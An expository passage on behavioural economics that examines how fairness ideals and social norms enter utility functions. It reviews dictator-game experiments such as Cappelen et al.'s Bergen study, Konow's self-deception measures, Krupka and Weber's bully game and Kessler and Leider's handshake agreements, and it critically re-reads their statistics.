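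Take again the student who produced 800 of the 1,000 kroner by investing 200 at the high rate, while the partner invested 100 at the low rate. When the penalty is divided by the total, X, a dictator keeps m + γX/b, or the whole sum if that is smaller. A student who keeps 800 could therefore be a libertarian with an enormous b, a liberal egalitarian with a b of 7.5γ, or a strict egalitarian with a b of 3.3γ.

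A second choice can separate the two. Suppose the same student also invests 100 kroner with another partner, who has the same rate and invests the same amount, so that each produces 400. All three ideals call for an equal split.

| Ideal | Fair share of the first 1,000 | Weight that explains keeping 800 | Kept from the second total of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | 800 | Very large | 400 |
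| Liberal egalitarian | 667 | 7.5γ | 507 |
| Strict egalitarian | 500 | 3.3γ | 640 |

The three ideals imply the same fair split in the second case, so the amount the student keeps there depends only on the weight. An observer can infer the weight from that amount, then use it to infer the ideal from the student's choice in the first case. This works only if the student has the same weight and ideal in both cases and chooses without error.

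Fairness ideals can be told apart by how each person's offers change with how much each partner invested and at what rate of return. The average offer across a group can't distinguish them. Under any ideal, two partners' fair shares add up to the total, so the average fair offer is always half.

### The experiment in Bergen

Cappelen and colleagues designed their experiment to produce such variation. They recruited 96 first-year students at the Norwegian School of Economics and Business Administration and gave each 300 kroner, then worth about 50 dollars. A random draw decided whether a student's investments would double or quadruple. Each student played two games, one with a partner who had the same rate of return and one with a partner who had the other. They could invest 0, 100 or 200 kroner in each game, up to 300 in all, and kept whatever they did not invest.

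In each game, each partner saw the rates and investments and proposed a division of the joint income. One randomly chosen proposal from one of the two games determined a student's payment. A software fault spoiled one pair's proposals in one game, leaving 190 proposals.

Write a₁ for a student's rate of return, q₁ for their investment, q₂ for the partner's investment and X for the total income. The student's fair share is then

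- X/2 for a strict egalitarian
- X × q₁/(q₁ + q₂) for a liberal egalitarian
- a₁q₁ for a libertarian.

The divisions fell into four groups of similar size:

| Rates of return | Investments | Divisions | How the ideals compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 44 | All three call for an equal split |
| Same | Different | 50 | Only strict egalitarians favour an equal split |
| Different | Same | 54 | Only libertarians object to an equal split |
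| Different | Different | 42 | The ideals generally differ |

The last group has an exception. If one partner invests 100 kroner at the high rate and the other invests 200 at the low rate, each produces 400. Strict egalitarians and libertarians both favour an equal split, while liberal egalitarians would give two thirds to the larger investor.

Even without a model of ideals, the proposals show that students cared who had produced the money. In their 2005 working paper, Cappelen and colleagues report a simple regression in which students kept about 94 percent of each extra krone they had produced themselves, but only 67 percent of each extra krone their partner had produced. If all the students had been strict egalitarians, the two figures should have been about the same.

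### From choices to estimates

The researchers could not solve for each student's ideal and weight as in the example. Real students round and make mistakes, and most offered so little that their choices fit all three ideals. The researchers therefore estimated how ideals and weights were distributed across the whole group.

Their model adds a random element to the utility V of keeping each multiple of 50 kroner. The distribution they chose for this element makes the probability of keeping an amount y proportional to e raised to the power V(y). In the model, students usually choose something close to their best option, and large mistakes are rare.

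They also assumed that b follows a log-normal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve), which rules out negative weights but allows some very large ones. For each student and each ideal, they calculated how probable the student's two choices would be at every possible b, and averaged the results over the distribution of b. They then averaged over the three ideals, counting each in proportion to its share of the population. The estimates are the shares and parameters that make the students' actual choices most probable.

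In the published version, 43.5 percent of students are strict egalitarians, 38.1 percent are liberal egalitarians and 18.4 percent are libertarians. Leaving out any one ideal makes the model fit much worse. The estimate of γ is 28.359, with money in thousands of kroner, and the logarithm of b has a mean of 5.385 and a standard deviation of 3.371.

#### How many students gave up nothing?

These numbers let us calculate what share of students would keep everything. A student whose ideal is an equal split gives something only if b is above 2γ, or 56.7. The logarithm of 56.7 is 4.04, which is 0.40 standard deviations below the mean, and 34.5 percent of a bell curve lies below that point. This matches the team's figure of about 35 percent. The team describes another 30 percent as compromising and the remaining 35 percent as acting mostly in line with their ideal.

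The first group would make up 31 or 38 percent if the mean of log b were one standard error higher or lower. Its share also depends on the fairness ideal. Among libertarians who have produced 800 of 1,000 kroner, 45 percent put too little weight on fairness to give anything, compared with 29 percent of libertarians who have produced 200. Someone who keeps everything may therefore still care about fairness.

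The weights vary widely, with one standard deviation multiplying or dividing b by 29. The median b is 218, or 7.7γ. A student whose ideal is an equal split would prefer to keep 63 percent of the total at the median weight, 50.4 percent at one standard deviation above it, and everything at one standard deviation below. A few huge values pull the mean of b to about 64,000, nearly 300 times the median. The median is therefore the better choice for modelling a typical person, because someone with the mean weight would follow the norm almost perfectly.

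#### Where the equal splits come from

Twenty-seven percent of the offers were exactly half the money, and the model reproduces this figure through rounding. With 1,000 kroner to divide, a student whose ideal is an equal split prefers keeping 500 to keeping 550 if b is above 40γ. About 31 percent of the estimated distribution lies above that point.

Students with other ideals also choose equal splits. Liberal egalitarians favour them whenever the two investments are the same. Some students choose half as a compromise, such as a libertarian who has produced 200 of 1,000 kroner and has a b of 3.3γ.

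The choices contain almost no information about the size of the large weights. A student with a b of 100γ and one with a b of 10,000γ would both round to the same equal split. The estimate for the top of the distribution therefore comes from the assumed log-normal shape, and a different shape could fit the same choices with a much smaller mean.

### How firm are the estimated ideals?

The 2005 working paper, which used a constant weight on the penalty, ranked the two largest groups in the opposite order. In it, Cappelen and colleagues estimated 39.7 percent strict egalitarians, 43.4 percent liberal egalitarians and 16.8 percent libertarians. The data were the same, so the difference in ranking comes from the formula.

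The standard errors are too large for the ranking of the shares to mean much. They are about 9 percentage points for each egalitarian share and 6 to 7 points for the libertarian share, while no share changed by more than 5.3 points between the versions. Because the shares must add up to 100 percent, these figures imply a standard error of about 17 points for the gap between the two egalitarian shares. That gap is 5.4 points in one version and 3.7 points in the opposite direction in the other, so the data are compatible with either group being considerably larger.

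The working paper also divides the students differently: 30 percent have no interior optimum, 40 percent compromise and 30 percent care mainly about fairness. But repeating the threshold calculation with the earlier estimates, for a total of 1,000 kroner, puts 36 percent below the threshold. The apparent rise from 30 to 35 percent therefore comes mostly from how the team read their graphs.

The comparison is more informative about the penalty itself. The two versions have the same number of parameters, but the students' choices are about 16,000 times as probable under the version that divides by the total. This supports the evidence from experiments on stakes that a constant weight per krone is wrong.

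The working paper also considered a fourth ideal, a weaker form of strict egalitarianism in which the partners first get their investments back and then share the rest equally. Under it, the student who invested 200 kroner in the first example would deserve 550 instead of 500. In most situations the two forms give such similar amounts that the experiment could not distinguish them, and leaving out the weaker one hardly affected the fit.

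#### Changing the source of the errors

The assumption about errors matters more than the scaling of the penalty. Conte and Moffatt (2010), in *The Econometric Modelling of Social Preferences*, used the same 190 divisions and the same three ideals to compare five ways of introducing randomness. They simulated 10,000 datasets from each model to check whether the model reproduced the proportion of students who split equally and the proportion who kept everything.

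| Where the randomness enters | Strict egalitarian | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian | Reproduces equal splits? | Reproduces keeping everything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of each option (the original model) | 44% | 38% | 18% | Yes | No |
| Amount kept | 52% | 46% | 2% | No | Yes |
| Amount kept, with a chance of following the ideal exactly | 51% | 29% | 21% | Yes | Yes |
| Weight, redrawn for each choice, with the same chance | 44% | 29% | 27% | No | Yes |
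| Number of 50-kroner notes kept beyond the ideal, with the same chance | 48% | 18% | 34% | Yes | Yes |

Strict egalitarians are the largest group in every row, at 44 to 52 percent. The shares of libertarians and liberal egalitarians vary so much that the experiment provides little evidence of their size. One reason is that each student had only one partner with a different rate of return, so only one of the student's two choices could distinguish a libertarian from a liberal egalitarian.

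The original model predicts too few students who keep everything, and its estimate of γ shows why. At that estimate, an extra 50 kroner raises utility by 1.42, so a completely selfish student is about four times as likely to keep any given amount as to keep 50 kroner less. Such a student would still leave something for the partner by mistake about a quarter of the time, which seems too often for someone who wants all the money.

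In the two models that reproduce both proportions, students follow their ideal exactly in about 39 percent of choices. A quadratic penalty cannot produce this without rounding, so these models add exact adherence as a separate possibility. Yet the typical weight hardly changes. In the third row of the table, the median choice before errors exceeds the ideal by 16 percent of the total, compared with 13 percent in the original model. The data are therefore more informative about how far a typical student departs from their ideal than about how many students hold each ideal.

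Even with their preferred models, Conte and Moffatt could not confidently assign many individual students to one fairness ideal. They suggest that more choices per student might help.

The shares may also not apply outside this group, because business students may differ from other people in both their ideals and their weights. The broad samples that Fehr and Charness reviewed had a higher proportion of inequality-averse people, but this could reflect a difference in what people think fair or in how much they care.

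### What if people choose a convenient norm?

So far we have assumed that each person has a fixed ideal of fairness. But people may adopt whichever ideal lets them keep the most, and then follow it faithfully. They would seem to care a great deal about fairness while giving up very little for it.

Konow (2000), in *Fair Shares*, builds this possibility into the utility function. In his model, people have an honest view of what is fair, but they can persuade themselves of something more convenient. They suffer from taking more than they believe is fair, and also from believing something that differs from their honest view. With quadratic costs and each dollar worth one unit of utility, a simple version is

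U = y − (β/2)(y − f)² − (k/2)(f − m)²

where m is the honest norm, f is what the person has come to believe is fair, and k measures how hard it is to deceive oneself. The person chooses both f and y, and the solution is

f* = m + 1/k

y* = m + 1/k + 1/β

Suppose the honest norm is to keep 50 of 100 dollars, and both β and k are 0.1. The dictator comes to believe that keeping 60 is fair, and keeps 70. An observer who assumes a norm of 50 would infer a β of 0.05, half its true value. An observer who sees only the 70 dollars cannot tell whether the dictator deceives themselves easily or cares little about fairness.

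The general version of Konow's model also implies that people who suffer more from being unfair take less but deceive themselves more, because they have more to gain from believing that what they take is fair.

#### Measuring self-deception

Konow observed the honest norm by asking people with no stake in the outcome to divide other people's earnings. Students at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles prepared letters for mailing, in pairs. In one treatment, students earned 50 cents per letter, and some prepared more letters than others. In the other, all students prepared ten letters, but the experimenter arbitrarily credited one member of each pair with more money per letter.

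When the difference in credits was arbitrary, 21 of the 24 disinterested dictators split the earnings equally. When the difference came from the number of letters, they gave shares roughly in proportion to the work. In a second version of this treatment, where the form showed only the pair's total earnings, 79 percent of divisions were exactly proportional. These choices fit Konow's accountability principle, which is the same as the liberal egalitarian ideal.

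This result is somewhat at odds with the large share of strict egalitarians in Bergen, since a strict egalitarian would ignore the number of letters. The difference between the tasks may explain this. Most of the Norwegian students invested all 300 kroner across their two games, so a student who invested less in one game usually invested more in the other. They may have seen little reason to reward a partner for investing 200 instead of 100, while more letters in the same five minutes clearly meant more work. If so, the shares of the three ideals describe how people judged a particular task and may not carry over to another.

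Konow then used the arbitrary credits to measure self-deception. Dictators who had received the higher credit first divided money between themselves and a partner. Then, without warning, they were asked to divide money between two strangers, one with the high credit and one with the low. They had no stake in the second division, but the first had given them a reason to persuade themselves that people with higher credits deserved more.

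On average, dictators who took more than half kept 73 percent for themselves, then gave 59 percent to the stranger in the position they had just occupied. Konow treats the 59 percent as the share they had come to believe was fair. By this measure, 9 of the 23 percentage points they took above an equal split came from self-deception, and the other 14 from knowingly taking too much. One participant who had deceived themselves explained that they had believed they were "getting more money for a reason".

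In his own summary, Konow gives self-deception a larger role. He looked at the 17 unfair dictators whose choices fitted the model and calculated what percentage of each one's excess came from self-deception. Twelve of them had deceived themselves to some extent, and the average percentage was 57. The group averages give a lower figure, 39 percent, which weights each dictator by how much extra they took.

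If the weight b is γ divided by the excess share, an observer who takes the group averages at face value and assumes a norm of half would estimate b at 4.3γ. Measuring the excess from what these dictators apparently believed was fair would raise the estimate to 7.1γ.

The second division may not measure beliefs perfectly. Some dictators may have repeated their first division to appear consistent to the experimenter, who could identify them. That would exaggerate self-deception. On the other hand, almost a quarter of the unfair dictators doubted that their partner existed, so they could keep the money without feeling unfair and then divide it equally between the strangers. Without these doubters, the average rises from 57 percent to 71. With so few unfair dictators, none of these percentages is precise, but it would be hard to explain all their behaviour by a low weight alone.

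#### Avoiding the question

People can also keep their norm but avoid finding out whether they are breaking it. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber had people choose between two options in a dictator game and let some of them leave the link between their action and its result uncertain, either to themselves or to the person affected. Those people behaved significantly less generously than people for whom the link was clear. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, used a double-blind design meant to rule out other explanations and confirmed that fair behaviour declines when people can ignore the consequences at no cost.

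A later experiment, *Do I Really Want to Know?*, found that the choice to remain ignorant was related to measures of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own views. This suggests that some people avoid information because they care about fairness. A modeller who saw only their selfish choices would infer that they put a low weight on the penalty, when they may put a substantial weight on it and avoid it by staying ignorant.

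#### Did the Norwegian students pick convenient ideals?

Cappelen and colleagues tested for this by comparing situations where the ideals agree with situations where they differ. When both partners have the same rate and investment, every ideal gives each of them half, so a student gains nothing by choosing among the ideals. In the other 146 divisions, a student who always adopted the most favourable of the three could justify keeping 59.3 percent on average.

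The students demanded 71 percent of the total when the ideals agreed and 73 percent when they differed. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.28). The team conclude that some students may have chosen their ideals opportunistically, but see little reason to think that enough did so to invalidate the results.

This conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The p-value implies that the standard error of the difference is nearly 4 percentage points. If all students had picked the most convenient ideal, demands would have risen by less than the full 9.3 points, because about 30 percent of students demanded everything in either case. A rise of around 6 points seems plausible. The observed rise of 2.2 points is about one standard error below that and about half a standard error above zero, so the test can hardly distinguish a case where all students were opportunistic from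 one where none were.

The team also checked for a more stable bias, in which students with the high rate become libertarians and those with the low rate become egalitarians. The estimated model fitted the offers of both groups reasonably well, which is some evidence against a strong bias of this kind, but a model with three ideals and widely varying weights can fit many patterns. Konow tested for bias more directly, by observing what the same person did once their own money was no longer involved.

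### Estimates from many choices per person

With more choices per person, researchers can estimate several motives for each individual. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had 73 undergraduates repeatedly choose between two options, each with a payoff for themselves and a payoff for another participant. Each payoff was a random number of points from 1 to 5. The participants also predicted each other's choices, so the researchers could estimate what people wanted separately from what they expected others to want.

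The researchers compared 526 utility functions. The one they selected has separate weights for a person's own payoff, the other person's payoff, being behind and being ahead. It also raises payoff differences to powers estimated from people's choices. The average weight on being ahead (0.26) was larger than the average weight on being behind (0.02), and 68 percent of individuals showed the same pattern. Fehr and Schmidt assume the opposite, that the weight on being ahead never exceeds the weight on being behind.

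Stanley and colleagues report that people weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as the other person's. This figure is the average of individual ratios for the 30 participants for whom they calculated one, after excluding people with negative weights. Such an average is sensitive to a few very high ratios. In the same group, a person's own payoff received 75.5 percent of the combined weight on average, which corresponds to a ratio of about three. Dividing one average weight by the other for all 73 participants gives a ratio of about 14. None of these figures includes the separate penalty for being ahead, which also gives people a reason to be generous.

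Bolton and Ockenfels' example of a quadratic penalty for departing from an equal share of the total ranked 454th of the 526 functions and predicted little better than chance once the researchers adjusted for its number of parameters. The other well-known models also did badly, partly because many competing functions had more flexible curvature. Charness and Rabin's model ranked 268th and Fehr and Schmidt's 292nd. In the selected function, the penalty for inequality grows with the payoff gap raised to the power 1.38, which is between a proportional penalty and a quadratic one. Simulations suggest that the true average power is somewhat higher.

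This evidence covers only one norm, the equal share, in one kind of game. Participants received course credit, not money that depended on their choices, and they knew they might meet the same person again. Nobody had earned the payoffs, so the experiment could not reveal a libertarian or liberal egalitarian ideal. Someone who saw nothing unfair in random inequality would appear to have a low guilt weight. In this respect the design resembles the 44 Norwegian divisions in which all the ideals agreed. The experiment can measure the guilt weight if everyone accepts equality as the norm, but it cannot test whether they do.

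Individual estimates remain imprecise even with about 60 choices per person. When Stanley and colleagues simulated people with known preferences and then estimated those preferences, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.83 for the weight on one's own payoff but only 0.60 for guilt. The Norwegian study had two choices per student, which helps explain why it could estimate a distribution of weights but not classify individuals.

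The participants' predictions show that people can also misjudge what others care about. Before seeing a partner's choices, participants expected envy to be stronger than guilt, and expected others to weigh a stranger's payoff about a third as much as their own. In the actual choices, this fraction was only about a fourteenth on average. Asking people how much others care about fairness is therefore a poor substitute for observing what those others give up for it.

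## Do norms explain behaviour better than preferences over outcomes?

Suppose a dictator has 10 dollars and can give any of it to a recipient who has nothing. Now suppose that each starts with 5 dollars instead, and the dictator can give away any of their own money or take any of the recipient's. In both games the dictator can end up with any whole number of dollars from 0 to 10, and the recipient gets the rest. People who care only about the final amounts should choose the same division in both games, whether they are selfish, altruistic or inequity-averse.

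Krupka and Weber, who call the second game the "bully" game, ran both games with students at Carnegie Mellon University. The students made their choices in private.

| Recipient ends up with | Standard game (52 dictators) | Bully game (54 dictators) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 30% |
| 1 to 4 dollars | 46% | 28% |
| 5 dollars | 15% | 33% |
| More than 5 dollars | 8% | 9% |

About as many dictators left the recipient with nothing in the bully game as in the standard game, but more split the money equally instead of giving a small amount. The average recipient got 2.46 dollars in the standard game and 3.11 in the bully game. When Cox and Sadiraj let dictators take money, they added new divisions to the game, so fixed preferences over outcomes could explain the change in behaviour. The standard and bully games offer the same divisions, so such preferences can't explain the difference between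 them. A penalty for departing from a norm about the final division can't explain it either, for the same reason. The norm has to apply to the dictator's action, and taking a dollar has to be a worse violation than not giving one.

### Paying people to predict the norm

Krupka and Weber measured disapproval of taking separately, rather than inferring it from these results. They asked 199 people who never played either game to read about one of the games and rate each of the dictator's options as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. The raters earned 5 or 10 dollars if their rating of a randomly chosen option matched the most common one in their session.

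The payment gives raters a reason to predict what others will say, whatever their own views. They could match in many ways, for instance by all ticking the first box, but they cannot talk to each other, so a shared sense of what is appropriate is the most obvious thing to coordinate on. Krupka and Weber scored the four ratings as −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1 and averaged them.

| Dictator keeps | Standard game | Bully game |
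|---|---|---|
| 5 dollars | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 6 dollars | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| 7 dollars | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| 8 dollars | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| 9 dollars | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| 10 dollars | −0.80 | −0.90 |

An equal split is the most appropriate choice in both games, but the games differ in how bad the other options are. A model that describes the norm only by a single fair action would miss this difference.

The ratings predict more equal splits in the bully game than in the standard game. Keeping 6 dollars instead of 5 lowers the appropriateness rating by 0.73 points in the standard game and 1.02 in the bully game, and every larger amount is also rated further below an equal split in the bully game. But once a bully has taken something, taking more lowers the rating only a little. Going from 8 dollars to 10 lowers it by 0.36 points in the standard game and 0.23 in the bully game. The ratings therefore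 also predict that, among people who leave the recipient less than half, a larger share will take everything in the bully game.

The first prediction clearly held. The second has weaker support. Of these dictators, 40 percent kept everything in the standard game and 52 percent did in the bully game. With 40 and 31 people in the two groups, the gap is only about one standard error by a simple calculation. The p-value for the gap is 0.03 in Krupka and Weber's regression, which allows for class size and similarities within a session.

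### How stable is the weight?

To estimate how much dictators care about the ratings, Krupka and Weber use the utility function

U = γπ + ωN

where π is the money the dictator keeps, N is the average rating of the action, and ω is the weight on it. As in the Norwegian study, the model adds a random element to each choice. Since N runs from −1 to 1, a person would give up 2ω/γ dollars to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate.

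They also had their raters judge the options in two earlier experiments. In one, by Lazear and colleagues, dictators could leave the game with the full 10 dollars without the recipient ever learning about it. Average gifts fell by about half. Leaving gives both players the same payoffs as staying and giving nothing, but raters scored leaving at −0.07 and staying and keeping everything at −0.82. In the other, by List, dictators divided 5 dollars, and some could also take 1 dollar of the recipient's own money. When they had that option, many took the dollar and far fewer split equally. Raters scored giving nothing at −0.75 in the ordinary version and −0.26 when the dictator could have taken money.

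| Experiment | Weight on money (γ) | Weight on appropriateness (ω) | Dollars given up (2ω/γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard and bully games | 0.66 | 1.86 | 5.66 |
| Option to leave | 0.81 | 2.30 | 5.68 |
| Option to take a dollar | 1.46 | 1.94 | 2.67 |
| All three together | 0.75 | 1.86 | 4.95 |

Krupka and Weber conclude that people's willingness to pay for appropriate behaviour is generally stable, since no single weight differed significantly between the experiments in their pooled analysis. The first two rows agree remarkably well, but the third does not match them. Going by the log-likelihoods they report, the choices are more than a trillion times as probable when each experiment has its own two weights as when all three share the same ones. Four extra parameters would not normally improve the fit that much. The comparison treats the average ratings as exact, which exaggerates the evidence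 against common weights, but probably not by enough to make them tenable.

Differences in the stakes may explain why the weight looks unstable in dollars. Dictators divided 10 dollars in the first two experiments and 5 in List's, and they would give up 57, 57 and 53 percent of the sum. The weight looks quite stable as a share of the stakes, which fits the earlier evidence that a penalty should grow with the total. Krupka and Weber also found that weights from the 10-dollar games predict too much fairness when people divide 5 dollars.

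Within each experiment, the weight on appropriateness did not differ significantly between the ordinary version and the altered one, so a change in the ratings is enough to account for the change in behaviour. In a game where dictators can avoid learning how their choice affects the recipient, many stay ignorant and fewer choose fairly. The same weights also predict this main pattern.

### Do the ratings measure a norm?

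Raters were probably not just reporting what they expected dictators to do, because they would then have had to expect almost everyone to split equally, and few dictators do. Krupka and Weber also cite a study of tipping and punctuality in which foreign-born students gave different ratings when trying to match American students than when trying to match people from their own country. The differences followed known differences in custom, so raters seem able to report a norm that need not be their own.

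A more serious worry is that people may adjust their ratings to excuse their own behaviour. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, had 76 students in Maastricht play a dictator game with 10 euros before rating the options, and had 38 others rate the options without playing. Dictators were paid for matching other dictators' ratings and recipients for matching other recipients' ratings, so each group could have settled on ratings that suited it.

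| Dictator keeps | Spectators | Dictators | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 euros | −0.81 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| 8 euros | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.35 |
| 6 euros | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 5 euros | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

No difference between the groups was statistically significant. With 38 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.2, which is about the size of the gap between giving and taking. But dictators rated keeping everything slightly more harshly than the other groups did, so there is no sign that their role biased them towards leniency.

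Erkut and her co-authors contrast this with an experiment by Rustichini and Villeval, in which people who had acted unfairly later adjusted their personal judgements of fairness to match their behaviour. Konow's dictators did much the same. People can apparently know what others consider appropriate and still adopt a more convenient view themselves. If a person's utility function contains this private view rather than the shared one, then N is the wrong norm for that person, and the estimated ω will be too low.

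#### A replication with a broader sample

Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, used Krupka and Weber's method to repeat the ratings of the standard and bully games with a representative online sample of 751 Americans. Averaged over the five divisions that favour the dictator, taking scored 0.22 points below giving, compared with 0.19 in the original study. Only 3 of the 22 average ratings differed significantly from the original students' ratings, and paying people for matching others' ratings made no detectable difference.

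The replication also exposed a weakness in this method, as almost half of the people using it failed their first try at a question about how to do the task, which they had to answer correctly before going on. Their confusion is understandable, because raters are told to say what they believe is appropriate but are paid for correctly guessing everyone else's answers.

Huffman and colleagues asked another group to say what they thought was socially appropriate, with no guessing and no bonus. Fewer than a tenth of this group misunderstood, and their gap between giving and taking was 0.43, almost twice as large. Their ratings also predicted the original students' choices best, but the evidence is weak, since the choices are only about five times as probable under these ratings as under Krupka and Weber's own. Huffman and colleagues warn that unpaid answers may be less honest where the norm is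 controversial.

They did not repeat the games. The evidence that people *rate* taking as worse than giving now comes from two quite different samples, but the behaviour they used it to predict still comes only from the original 106 students.

### Measuring the weight at a traffic light

Krupka and Weber measure the norm independently, but they infer the weight from the choices they want to explain. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2016) measure the weight in a separate task, in which participants guide a figure past a series of red traffic lights. The stated rule is to wait for green. Waiting costs the participant money, crossing on red brings no penalty, and no other participant gains or loses either way.

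People who care only about outcomes have no reason to wait, however generous they are. The time someone waits should therefore reflect how much they care about following rules for their own sake. If people also give in experiments because they care about following rules, those who wait longer should give more.

Broadly, they were. Those who waited longer gave more as dictators and demanded larger offers as responders in ultimatum games. They also returned more in trust games, in which one player sends money, the experimenters multiply it, and the other player decides how much to send back. In repeated public goods games, groups of people who had waited sustained their contributions better than groups who had not.

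The ultimatum result is the most useful for comparing models. Simple altruists would give more as dictators but would have no reason to reject a low offer. Inequity aversion can explain both behaviours, but not why either should be correlated with waiting at a light that protects nobody.

Obedience could also link rule-following to giving, since someone who follows a pointless rule because an experimenter wrote it down may also give because they suspect the experimenter wants them to. The task cannot separate general respect for norms from deference to the experimenter. It also ranks people without giving a value for β, because waiting is measured in seconds and unfairness in dollars.

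### Creating a norm with a handshake

Another way to test for norms is to create one and leave the payoffs alone. Kessler and Leider did this with their handshake agreements. Participants played ten rounds each of two games, with a new anonymous partner every round. Before each round, they said which of three contracts they would accept:

- a minimum, which the computer enforced
- a handshake, which read "We agree to each take action" followed by the choice that was best for the pair, and which nothing enforced
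- a combination of the two.

The computer then drew one of the contracts or none, and a drawn contract took effect only if both partners had asked for it. Kessler and Leider could compare people who got a handshake with equally willing people who did not by looking at those who had asked for all three contracts.

Three of the games were the public good, the joint project and the pricing game described earlier. In the fourth, the double dictator game, each player picks a number from 0 to 10, and each point costs them 2 units of money and gives their partner 6. The joint project and the pricing game have strategic complements. In the other two games, a selfish player's best action doesn't depend on what their partner does.

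The handshake raised average actions in all four games, by 30 to 90 percent compared with no contract. The next table uses Kessler and Leider's regression estimates to show how far each contract moved people, as a percentage of the distance from the selfish choice to the best choice for the pair.

| Game | Minimum | Handshake | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 15 | 18 | 31 |
| Double dictator | 7 | 16 | 20 |
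| Joint project (complements) | 6 | 22 | 21 |
| Pricing (complements) | −5 | 27 | 22 |

An unenforceable agreement had a larger effect than the enforced minimum in every row of the table. In the pricing game, adding the minimum to an informal agreement even made outcomes worse, perhaps because it gave nervous players a safe low bid to fall back on.

Kessler and Leider consider their prediction of a larger effect with complements confirmed, because the handshake had a clearly larger effect than the minimum in both games with complements and in neither of the others. But this comparison also depends on the minimum's effect, which was largest in the public good game, where many people would otherwise have chosen less. Comparing the handshake's effects across games gives a more mixed answer. Among the people who played the double dictator and pricing games, the effects were 16 and 27 percent,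 a difference of about three standard errors. Among those who played the other two games, the effects were 18 and 22 percent, a difference smaller than its standard error.

#### Is it the norm or the expectations?

The handshake also changed what people expected of each other. In the double dictator game, people without a contract guessed that their partners would go 27 percent of the way to the best action. A handshake raised that guess to 59 percent. Kessler and Leider estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the handshake's effect was direct, and that the rest came from this change in expectations.

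In the public good game and the double dictator game, what players expect their partner to give shouldn't affect their own giving if they are selfish or follow a fixed norm. Yet in both games, each extra unit that people expected from their partner went with about 0.3 extra units of their own. Some may have felt bound by the agreement only if their partner was likely to keep it. Others may have decided to be generous first and then assumed that their partner was like them.

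Kessler and Leider point out that agreements between selfish players could not have helped, because the selfish equilibria are all at or near the lowest action. Inequity aversion is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the double dictator game, a player with a guilt weight above 0.25 would want to match any number their partner picks, so every equal pair of numbers is an equilibrium between two such players. They could use a handshake to choose one of these equilibria, even with no norm in either player's utility function.

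Inequity aversion doesn't explain some of the behaviour. An inequity-averse player never gives more than they expect to get, because that would cost them money and leave them with less than their partner. Under a handshake, players in the double dictator game gave more than they guessed their partner would give in 14 percent of choices, excluding players who guessed the maximum.

A second clue is that in each game, between 9 and 20 percent of participants asked for the handshake much less often in the later rounds. This lost them money, since a handshake makes the partner more generous and isn't binding. These people had done more than their partners in the early rounds and were now doing less. Kessler and Leider suggest that they did not want to make a promise they expected to break. If so, breaking the agreement lowers their utility without changing anyone's payoff, as a norm penalty would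 imply. The groups had only 7 to 20 people per game, and Kessler and Leider identified them after seeing how they behaved.

The norm seems to apply even to people who have not made a promise themselves. In further sessions, only one partner decided whether there would be a handshake. The handshake raised that partner's actions by 17 percent of the distance in the double dictator game and 25 percent in the pricing game. It raised the other partner's actions nearly as much, by 15 and 22 percent.

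### Can a modeller with a free choice of norm fit anything?

If dictators give less when they could also take money, a modeller can say that the norm has become more lenient. If they had given more, the modeller could have said that the chance to take reminded them of their duties, so a theory this flexible predicts neither result. Outcome-based models are less flexible. Fehr and Schmidt's model keeps the same form from one game to the next, so it can be clearly wrong about a game.

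Ratings from separate people remove much of this freedom, because they could have failed to match behaviour. But researchers have to collect new ratings for every game, and the ratings don't explain why raters judge as they do. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's theory of injunctive norms derives the norm from the payoffs instead. For each outcome, it calculates total dissatisfaction by adding up how much better each player could have done at every other outcome. The norm is the outcome with the smallest total.

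Suppose a dictator can keep 10, 5 or 0 of 10 dollars. If the dictator keeps everything, the recipient gets 5 dollars less than under an equal split and 10 less than if the dictator kept nothing, so the total shortfall is 15. Under an equal split, each player gets 5 dollars less than under their best alternative, so the total is 10. Suppose the dictator can also take 5 dollars of the recipient's own money.

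| Dictator gets, recipient gets | Dissatisfaction without the option | Dissatisfaction with the option |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 | 15 | 20 |
| 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0, 10 | 15 | 30 |
| 15, −5 | – | 30 |

The equal split is the only norm when the dictator can only give. If the dictator can also take money from the recipient, giving nothing becomes just as appropriate, because leaving the recipient's money alone counts under the rule as giving something up.

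List's game has more options and a smaller amount to take, so the effect should be weaker. If the rule's scores run from −1 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, its score for giving nothing rises from −1 to 0 when dictators can take a dollar. The raters' score rose from −0.75 to −0.26. The rule correctly predicts the direction of the change and roughly predicts its size, with nothing fitted to the data.

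#### What would refute the rule?

The basic rule uses only payoffs, so it predicts that two games with the same payoffs have the same norm and that two actions with the same payoffs are equally appropriate. It also predicts that giving everything away in a dictator game is exactly as inappropriate as keeping everything, because the two outcomes differ only in who gets the money.

All three predictions fail. Ratings differ between the standard and bully games in both the original and the replication, although the payoffs are identical. Raters scored leaving Lazear's game at −0.07 and staying to keep the same 10 dollars at −0.82. In the standard game, raters scored giving everything away at 0.18 and keeping everything at −0.80.

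The shape of the rule's penalty is also wrong. In the standard game, the rule scores an equal split at 1 and keeping 6 dollars at 0.92, but raters' scores fell from 0.87 to 0.14. People seem to regard the first dollar beyond half as the most serious, which is much closer to a penalty with a kink at the equal split than to the smooth quadratic one the rule implies.

So payoffs alone cannot generate the norms that people report. A modeller could fix the rule by giving more weight to the loss of something a person already owns than to a missed gain, which would make taking worse than not giving. But that weight would be a new free parameter. To avoid the original objection, the modeller would have to estimate it from one set of games and use it, unchanged, to predict ratings in another.

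### Does the norm belong in the utility function at all?

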